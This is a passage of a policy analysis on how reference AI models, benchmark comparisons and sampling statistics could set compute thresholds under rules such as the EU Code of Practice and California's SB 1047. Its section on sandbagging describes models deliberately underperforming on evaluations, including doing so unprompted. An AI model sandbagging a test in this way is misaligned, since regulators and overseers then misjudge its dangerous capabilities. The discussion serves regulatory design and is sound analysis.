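A companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), considers when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. It proposes measuring the distance between the model's ability profiles before and after the change, either by adding up the differences in all abilities or by taking the largest single difference. In the invented example, the new model's scores differ from the reference's by 20, 10 and 20 points, so the total is 50 and the largest difference is 20. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because it counts every change and because successive changes in the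 same direction add up.

A distance ignores which model is better, so a regulator can't use it directly as a matching rule. A model that scored 80 on all three tests would be 60 points from the reference in total, further than the uneven model, yet it would obviously match. The regulator could count only the shortfalls, which are 0, 0 and 20 in the example. Limiting the largest shortfall to five points would be the same as an "every" rule with a five-point margin. The original distance is better for checking whether an updated version of the reference model still behaves like the version named in the rule.

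Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe CAPA, a measure that compares two models' answers question by question. It is 1 if the models always choose the same answers with full confidence, 0 if they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and negative if they agree less often than that. Two models can have identical profiles and still get different questions right. They think whether such differences matter is a normative choice, and they leave the cut-off for both measures to policymakers. For a compute threshold, two models that are equally capable of harm should count as matching even if they fail on different questions.

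### How many dimensions capability has

If every score depended on a single underlying ability and rose with it, all four rules would give the same answer. Researchers have used factor analysis, a method for explaining the correlations between test scores with a few hidden variables, to test how close this is to true.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie models' capabilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, so a developer could improve one while harming the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a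 general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variance. However, a single factor fitted the data poorly, so the paper added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

Later work mostly confirms that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The number of smaller factors depends partly on the statistical rule for which ones to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

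The general factor may largely reflect how big or new a model is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is mainly a stand-in for model size. Removing the effect of size from each score lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment for release date, because developers rarely publish the size of leading models. The first factor's share of the variance that the tests had in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the sample was small and the uncertainty interval for this fall includes zero.

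Zhu also tested how well a model's scores on other benchmarks predict its score on one left out of the analysis. This is closer to a regulator's problem, since a basket can never include every ability that matters. He used 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and four benchmarks of professional or agentic work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. Three factors predicted better than the average with every linear prediction method, and these methods worked best, but the average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

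An average that explains 77 percent of the variance in scores still leaves large errors for individual models. The typical error was about 0.47 standard deviations. On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an error of about 7 points, and two models with the same average would typically differ by about 10 points.

Some of these differences are consistent across a company's models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their general capability score predicted on a software benchmark, and lower on a test of locating places from images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If a regulator names one company's model as the reference, another company's models may therefore differ from it in predictable ways even when their average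 scores are equal.

The evidence supports using an average to find models in roughly the same class as the reference. It gives much less support for using an average as a measure of a particular dangerous ability, especially since Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, instructions and paid work, but not hacking or weapons.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union already has a rule that compares whole profiles. It is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns only the few developers with the most advanced models. Appendix 2 of that chapter (available online from the Future of Life Institute) reduces a developer's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference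 model". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a comparable exemption for models behind a reference.

The comparison is separate for each systemic risk, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. For a given risk, a safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
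2. The developer that relies on it has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, both of general capabilities and of those specific to the risk, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
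3. The developer knows of no differences, and has no other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in the risk.

If a model qualifies for a particular risk, its developer can skip independent external evaluation for that risk and does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to comply in full.

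The benchmark condition tolerates a negligible excess, and the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. But the Code also requires developers to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a biology test, and the uncertainty in the difference between the two models' scores is five points. A cautious developer might claim the exemption only if the new model scored 55 or lower. Better measurement would reduce the gap needed, so developers have a reason to test carefully. The Code gives no figure for the negligible excess or the safety margin.

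The visibility condition favours companies that already have a model on the market. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes this for another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. OpenAI could easily use one of its own earlier models as the reference, but not one of Anthropic's. A new company would probably have to rely on an open-weight model, and even then the parameters alone might not be enough. The condition is reasonable because two models with equal scores can differ in safeguards or tendencies that benchmarks do not show. It matters less for calibration, which depends on models' capabilities rather than their safety.

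The chapter also contains a much looser comparison, under which a developer does not have to follow the cybersecurity commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The commitment does not specify any tests, a margin, or how to treat a model that is better at some things and worse at others. If the open-weight model scored 60 on each test in the invented example, a developer could argue that its own model was inferior because it scored lower in biology, and a regulator could reply that it was superior because it scored higher in coding.

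### Exemptions and duties

The model with scores of 80, 70 and 40 would not qualify for the Code's exemption, because it exceeds the reference in coding and mathematics. If a regulator imposed duties only on models that at least equal the reference on every test, the same model would be exempt because it scores below the reference in biology.

How to settle unclear cases depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a dangerous model does more harm than imposing extra work on a harmless one, unclear cases should remain covered. A rule that grants exemptions should then err towards finding the new model more capable than the reference, and a rule that imposes duties should err towards finding a match. For example, an exemption might require scores at least five points below the reference, while duties might begin five points below it.

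This argument is strongest for classification, where a mistake affects one developer. Under calibration, the "any" rule's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the invented example would apply to every developer, however weak its model. Even people who want strict duties can worry about breadth. The Code's lead drafters, for example, wrote the chapter assuming that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to make sure that the AI Act's threshold continues to capture only the most advanced models.

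A regulator that calibrates on both a basket and dangerous-capability tests could apply the "any" rule only to the dangerous-capability tests and use an average for the basket. A gain in translation alone would then change the threshold only slightly.

### Sampling error

Even two equally capable models rarely get exactly the same score. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, which are a sample of the many that its designers could have written. For a model that gets 60 percent right, the standard error is

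√(0.6 × 0.4 / 198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

A 95 percent interval for a score on these 198 questions extends about seven points either way. Running the test many times averages out randomness in the model's answers but does not remove the error from the choice of questions. A law could define a match by the score on these questions. That error would then no longer affect the legal result, but the score would still be an imprecise measure of scientific ability.

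When two models answer the same n questions and their average scores are close, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. With about 200 questions and d at 20 percent, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If the models' successes were unrelated, d would be 48 percent and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Testing both models on the same questions is therefore more precise than comparing scores from different sets of questions.

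Without a margin, sampling error has opposite effects on the "every" and "any" rules. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference on six tests, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each. The new model would equal or beat the reference on all six about 1 time in 64, so the "every" rule would nearly always reject it, while the "any" rule would nearly always accept it. With a margin of two standard errors on each test, its chance of passing all six rises to 87 percent.

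Rankings of the best models can be just as uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimated three underlying abilities from models' answers to individual questions. For each ability, it calculated a range of statistically plausible ranks for each of the five models with the highest estimates. Every range included first place, and many covered dozens or hundreds of positions.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

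As in the uplift trial by Hong and colleagues, finding no significant difference does not show that two models are equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes the usual method for showing equivalence within a margin, called two one-sided tests. One test must rule out that the new model is worse than the reference model by more than the margin, and the other must rule out that it is better by more than the margin. With the usual 5 percent error rate, this is the same as requiring a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

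A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, compared 12 models' scores in the two languages using a margin of ten points. All 12 did equally well in both languages within that margin, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

Singh studied compressed models, which developers make smaller or cheaper to run and often describe as equivalent to the originals. He examined 16 claims of equivalence, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. In his own experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7 percent of the problems one version was right and the other was wrong. The scores were close because these differences mostly cancelled out.

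The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (2.93)² × d / m²,

where m is the margin as a fraction. This gives an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence if the models really are equal. Singh uses 2.49 instead of 2.93, which gives only about a 60 percent chance because both one-sided tests have to succeed. His estimate for a compressed model on GPQA questions is 749 for a two-point margin, and the larger multiplier raises it to about 1,040.

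A regulator would usually compare models that have less in common than a model and its compressed copy. If d is 20 percent, a two-point margin requires about 4,300 questions and a five-point margin about 690. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the smallest margin with an 80 percent chance of success is about nine points.

A duty rule only requires showing that the new model is not much worse than the reference, so a one-sided test is enough. The result can still depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the new model scores 57 and the reference 60 on the 198 questions, with d at 20 percent. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from 8 points worse to 2 points better. The regulator can't show that the new model is within five points of the reference, and the developer can't show that it is worse at all. The model would be covered if the developer had to prove that it falls short,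 and exempt if the regulator had to prove that it matches.

### What a margin means in compute

To calibrate a margin, the regulator also has to know how much training compute it represents. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain found that GPQA-diamond scores rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. MATH-level-5 scores rise by about 17 points for the same increase, with more variation between models. If a tenfold increase adds s points, a margin of m points corresponds to a factor of 10^(m/s) in compute.

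| Margin | Compute factor on GPQA-diamond | Compute factor on MATH-level-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 3.5 points | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 5 points | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 10 points | 6.8× | 3.9× |

A difference of one standard error on GPQA-diamond thus corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If a regulator accepted scores up to five points below the reference, the threshold would fall to about 40 percent of its level under an exact-match requirement.

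These factors may be too low. Denain's trends cover models from many developers, and the larger models tend to be newer, so some of the rise probably comes from better methods rather than more compute. For a single method, a tenfold increase in compute might add fewer than 12 points, and the same margin would then correspond to a larger factor. A regulator should measure the slope for the method that will set the threshold.

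The regulator can also choose the error it will accept and calculate how many questions it needs. On a test like GPQA-diamond, keeping the margin below a factor of 1.5 in compute means keeping it to about two points, which takes about 3,800 questions if d is 20 percent. If the rule uses an average, a large basket of tests could supply that many in total, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. Under the "every" rule, each test would need that many.

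## How contamination and test conditions change the result

A regulator can reduce sampling error by adding questions, but this does not remove other errors. A model may have been trained on the questions or on that type of task, been given too few tokens to finish, or underperformed on purpose. Each of these shifts its score in a known direction, which also shifts the threshold.

### Which way each error moves the threshold

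Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It distorts the comparison between the new model and the reference model only when it raises one model's score more than the other's.

| Error | Calibrated threshold | Classification of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| New model's score too high, for example from contamination | Too low | May be wrongly covered |
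| Reference model's score too high, for the same reason | Too high | May be wrongly exempt |
| New model's score too low, for example from sandbagging | Too high | May be wrongly exempt |
| Reference model's score too low, for example from a tight token limit | Too low | May be wrongly covered |

Denain found that GPQA-diamond scores rise 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an eight-point error changes the threshold by a factor of 4.6.

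Inflated scores are more likely to distort the threshold than depressed ones, because the model that matches the reference with the least compute sets the threshold. Suppose ten developers train models with between 2×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and only the largest model really matches the reference. If contamination raises the smallest model's score enough to match too, the threshold falls to a fifth of what it should be, even if the other nine scores are accurate. Before adopting a new threshold, a regulator should therefore use new questions to retest the model that sets it.

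### Memorised questions

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, to find out how far models had memorised GSM8K. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

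Scores fell by as much as 8 percent on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops.

In this case the error would have lowered a threshold, since a regulator would probably choose a leading model as its reference and find the inflated scores among smaller ones. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the same leaked questions can raise a small model's score and barely change a large one's.

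Contamination did not account for most of the small models' performance, though. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Practice in the type of task

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on similar tasks. The developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix by its effect on benchmark results, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons. The study covers 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. At equal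 training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

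The newer models' lead on MMLU depended heavily on the question format. They led by 6.8 points when they had to pick from a list of answers, but by only 0.8 points when the researchers left out the list and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so most of the 6.8-point lead probably came from skill at multiple choice.

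This affects a reference-model rule directly, because the reference gets older while the models compared with it are new. On raw scores, newer methods seem to match the reference with much less compute. If newer and older models trained with the same compute score the same after equal practice, the threshold should hardly fall. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress as the area between the best scores before November 2023 and the best scores overall, across the range of training compute. Giving the models equal practice shrank that area by about five-sixths. They found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH-level-5, which the Joint Research Centre's basket uses in whole or in part.

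The study doesn't show that gains from better training methods are illusory. It covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, and Magic's 48-fold gain was in predicting private code, where practice at multiple choice would help little. Held-out loss may be less sensitive to test preparation than benchmark scores are. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal practice on each of 24 benchmarks and found that a base model's loss before the practice predicted its scores afterwards. The benchmarks also ranked the models more consistently after the practice, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.52 to 0.76. Some of the unevenness in models' capability profiles is therefore probably due to unequal preparation.

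### Equal practice as a remedy

A regulator could copy this method by training both models on the same exercises before testing them. It would need permission and equipment to train each model, which is hard to arrange for a large closed model. The 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters.

The choice of training examples also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percent depending on the collection. Their alternative first trains the model on one question with a known answer, to teach it the format. The model then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the first question changed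 the results by less than 1 percent.

Several models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led it by an average of 27 points, but with this method that lead almost disappeared. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. Equal practice thus seems to remove the advantage of familiarity with the test but preserve at least some real differences.

Whether a regulator should give both models the same practice before testing depends on the ability being tested. Practice with multiple-choice questions raises a model's score without making it more dangerous, but practice at finding software flaws does make it more dangerous, and giving the reference model the same practice would hide that change. So it would be a mistake to equalise practice on dangerous-capability tests, except to learn what users could do with an open-weight model by training it further. On a general basket of tests, equalising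 practice is worthwhile where the regulator can train both models.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which the Joint Research Centre's basket includes in shortened form, consists of 500 repairs to public software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording for some of the problems.

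Many of the problems were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore nearly impossible to solve from the description alone, so a model could hardly score above 84 percent without memorization. The best models had reached 80.9 percent. Memorization helps most on these faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes to supply a detail missing from the task.

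A newer model is more likely than an older reference model to have been trained on these repairs and on discussions of them, so the threshold is again likely to fall too fast.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

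Private questions would have prevented much of the memorisation, but they are expensive to write and hard to keep private. GSM1k began with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205. Its creators had to send questions to the developers' servers to test closed models, so they held some problems back in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. A regulator could keep ordinary questions secret while it determines the threshold, then publish them so that developers can check the result. However, private questions don't prevent developers from training a model on similar tasks.

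### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer designs it or the model does it unprompted. In calibration, the next most efficient model that matches the reference limits the error. If the most efficient model would have set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but sandbags, and another developer's model matches the reference with 1.5×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.5 times too high. In classification, other models' results don't limit the error from sandbagging.

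Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator used the same methods as the developer and got a much better score, the regulator's score would count. This is a good safeguard against a developer that tests its model half-heartedly, but a weaker one against underperformance built into the model, which would also affect the regulator's runs.

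They also expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, because customers take a low score to mean a poor model. This is plausible for coding and mathematics, where a regulator can compare the official score with the one in the developer's advertising. It is much less plausible for private virology tests, since no company attracts customers with those results.

### How the running budget changes the verdict

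Scores also depend on how long a model may work on each task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, ran two models on 161 tasks at three levels of reasoning.

| Reasoning level | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% | 25.5 points |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% | 27.3 points |
| High | 60.2% | 55.9% | 4.3 points |

If GPT-5.4 were the reference and the rule allowed a five-point margin, Gemini 3.1 Pro would match it at the high level only.

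The effect can be larger on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, the British institute AISI varied the token budget on its hacking tasks and calculated the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the leading models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

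Suppose a regulator's reference is one of those leading models, with a recorded result of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens. The recent model's result is lower with the same number of tokens. If its result rises in a straight line on logarithmic scales, it passes 2 hours at about 16 million tokens, and at 50 million it looks twice as capable as the reference. But if the reference also gets 50 million tokens, the reference reaches 14 hours and the recent model is far behind again.

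Equal budgets prevent that mistake, but the regulator still has to choose the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and confirmed that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. If an older reference improved only from 1 hour to 2 hours over the same range, the recent model would fall short of it at 2.5 million tokens and match it from about 7.5 million upward. When the models are of different ages, these results count against Hobbhahn and colleagues' argument that a regulator only has to find relative differences and so doesn't need the best possible set-up for agent tests.

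McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets. If scores level off, as they did for every model on the medical benchmark HealthBench, the regulator can compare the models at that point. In other cases, scores may not level off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) adds that some models now keep improving well past the most compute they used on any one task in training. When scores don't level off, the regulator has to set the budget as a matter of policy, for example at what a plausible attacker could afford.

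A budget in money would follow that reasoning most closely, but it would buy more each year. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A budget in tokens stays fixed. A budget in operations would favour small models, which need fewer operations per token. A model a tenth the size of the reference would get ten times as many tokens, and could lower the threshold for that reason alone.

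### Testing the reference as it was or as it could be now

Tools and prompts keep improving after a model's release, so a regulator must decide whether to use the reference model's original score or retest the model with current methods.

In an invented example, the reference model scored 50 at release and scores 60 with today's tools. A model trained with a new method scores 60 with the same tools after 10^25 FLOP of training, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. If the regulator retests the reference model, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If it keeps the original score, the new method has to reach only 50, and the threshold is about 1.5×10^24 FLOP.

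The case for the original score is that it records the level of danger lawmakers had in mind. If a smaller model with modern tools can now do what worried them, the rule should cover it, even though the tools account for part of the change. The case for retesting is that a compute threshold is supposed to track progress in training, and testing both models the same way keeps progress in tools from being mistaken for progress in training. Retesting also compares the models more accurately, since many errors in the test then affect both. I think retesting better fits a law that names a model rather than a level of harm.

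 A legislature that cares about an absolute level of harm should write down the score and the test conditions instead.

### When the tests change or the reference disappears

Over several years, a regulator will have to replace tests that have leaked or become too easy. It can link the old basket of tests to the new one using models scored on both. If two such models scored 130 and 150 on the old basket and 40 and 60 on the new one, a reference model that scored 140 on the old basket should score about 50 on the new one.

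Contamination can distort this link without changing any model's rank. Suppose the stronger of the two linking models had seen some of the old questions and would otherwise have scored 145 on the old basket. The correct line then runs from an old score of 130 and a new score of 40 to an old score of 145 and a new score of 60, which puts the reference at 53.3 on the new basket. The faulty link puts the reference 3.3 points too low, so new models match it too easily.

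Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found this pattern in real data when estimating how fast quality-adjusted AI prices fall. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6, because the distances between models changed. A threshold also depends on those distances, so a stable ranking doesn't prove that a link is sound. The regulator should use many linking models and check whether the result changes when it leaves out suspect tests.

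Linking becomes essential if the developer withdraws the reference model, because nobody can then run it on new tests, give it equal practice or raise its token budget. Its old scores remain, but they apply only to the conditions under which it was tested. For example, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the software that models use to work on the tasks had a major upgrade in February 2026. Scores from before the upgrade are not directly comparable with later ones.

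The regulator could instead appoint a substitute that matched the reference while both were available, but each replacement adds error. If every comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points, as with about 200 shared questions in the earlier example, four replacements in a row have a combined standard error of 6.4 points, or a factor of 3.4 in compute at GPQA-diamond's rate. If a five-point margin also allows each substitute to be slightly weaker than the last, four replacements could lower the standard by 20 points. To avoid this, a law could require the developer to deposit a working copy of the reference model with the regulator before withdrawing it.

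## How the choice of reference model changes the threshold

A deposited copy of the reference model would let a regulator keep using it for decades, but a legislature may not want that. A model that was exceptional in 2024 is ordinary two years later, so a threshold tied to it covers more developers every year.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference is one named model, or a class of models from one date. It holds capability constant, so the threshold falls as methods improve. A moving reference is a description, such as "the best model of the previous year", that applies to stronger models over time. The AI Act's phrase "the most advanced" models is a moving reference.

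Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, while the largest training run grows fourfold. The best model of year 0 took 10^26 FLOP. (These figures are invented.)

| Year | Largest training run | Threshold if the reference is the best model of year 0 | Threshold if the reference is the best model of the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6×10^27 | 10^24 | 4×10^25 |
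| 3 | 6.4×10^27 | 10^23 | 1.6×10^26 |

By year 3 the two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,600. The moving threshold is always a fortieth of the largest run, so it rises only because the runs get larger. If developers kept their largest runs at 10^26 FLOP and improved only their methods, the moving threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP, while the models just below it became more capable every year.

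A fixed reference suits a law aimed at a particular harm. A model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous when a hundred companies can train one like it, unless defences have improved. A moving reference suits a law aimed at the unfamiliar risks of the newest models, or a small regulator that can supervise only a few companies. But it exempts older models once stronger ones exist, even if no one has shown the older models to be safe.

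### SB 1047 and the words "in 2024"

California bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, used a fixed reference in its early drafts. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of "covered models" to secure them, be able to shut them down, and test whether they could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition of a covered model changed repeatedly.

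| Text (2024) | Compute test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" | Similar expected performance on common benchmarks, or similar general capability despite a low score on one benchmark |
| 20 March | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" | Enough compute to be expected to perform at least about as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" |
| 8 April | More than 10^26 FLOP | As in March |
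| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing more than $100 million | None |
| 3 September (final) | As in June until 2027, then an amount set by a state agency, still costing more than $100 million | None |

A model was covered if it met either test. The March equivalence test is close to the calibrated threshold T(t) because it depends on how much compute a developer uses and what performance that compute should produce. A developer could apply the test before training. But the bill left each developer to estimate the performance, presumably for its own method, whereas a regulator that calibrates a threshold publishes one number for everyone.

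In the March draft, the phrase "in 2024" appeared in both tests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the Act (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, reports in a footnote that the phrase had been left in the compute test by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The text the California Legislature published on 8 April removes the phrase from the compute test but keeps it in the equivalence test.

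It made sense to leave "in 2024" out of the compute test and keep it in the equivalence test. In the compute test, a court could have read the phrase as limiting the bill to models trained that year. In the equivalence test, it fixed the reference as what 10^26 FLOP could produce in 2024. Without it, a developer would have compared its model with what 10^26 FLOP could produce at any date, including the present. Matching that with current methods takes about 10^26 FLOP, so the equivalence test would have added almost nothing to the compute test.

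### A reference class with no members

The bill's reference was a class of models rather than a named model, and the class was probably empty when Wiener proposed the bill. He told the Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far were believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP. Developers would therefore have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody could test.

The class was also broad, since two models trained with the same compute can score very differently on Epoch AI's index. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and it scores 129. The Llama 3.1 family gained 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a larger Llama trained with 10^26 FLOP would have scored about 132. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also scores 129, but its size and 18 trillion training tokens imply only about 7.9×10^24 FLOP. Scaled up to 10^26 FLOP, it would have scored about 138 at the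 same rate, or 146 at the Llama 2 family's rate of 15 points per tenfold increase. The phrase "a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024" could therefore cover models scoring anywhere from 132 to 146, even before allowing for reasoning training.

The benchmarks were undefined too. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and predicted that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Judiciary Committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The February draft had left this to industry best practice and standard-setting organisations, but the March draft dropped that provision.

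Critics and supporters of SB 1047 interpreted its test differently. *Block SB 1047*, an essay against the bill, describes the test as similar performance on any of several unspecified benchmarks. Under that reading, a model would have to match the reference model on only one benchmark, which usually gives a lower threshold than comparing averages. The bill refers to benchmarks used to quantify "general performance", which fits an average better.

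The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, conceded in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that it named no benchmarks. He thought this was probably the only workable approach, because developers can easily fake a good result on any given benchmark, and he expected official guidance and the courts to settle unclear cases. Leaving benchmark names out of the statute is sensible because tests leak and saturate quickly. But a developer planning an expensive run needs to know beforehand whether the model will count as a match, and a court can only decide that afterwards. A list of benchmarks that an agency updates every year would have met both concerns.

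### The exemption for models weaker than a safe one

SB 1047 had a second comparison, which could exempt a developer from most duties for a covered model. Under the February draft, the model qualified if it would score lower than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that had already qualified for the exemption. By April the new model also had to have no greater general capability than the reference. On 16 April the California Legislature renamed this provision the "limited duty exemption" and made applying for it optional.

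The two comparisons handled the main problem with a fixed reference. The class of 2024 set the lower limit of the bill's coverage. The safe reference could rise because whenever a developer tested a stronger model and found no hazardous capability, everyone with a weaker model could rely on the result. A chain of comparisons alone could not raise the reference, since each model had to score below the one before it. The safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice can also lose their status, which would lower the limit again.

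Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that the exemption dealt well with false positives, because a developer behind the frontier of safe models only had to point that out. In practice this would have been harder, because the developer had to predict before training that its model would score lower on every benchmark. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that average performance is predictable from compute, but performance on individual tasks is less so. A rule based on average scores with a safety margin would have been easier to apply.

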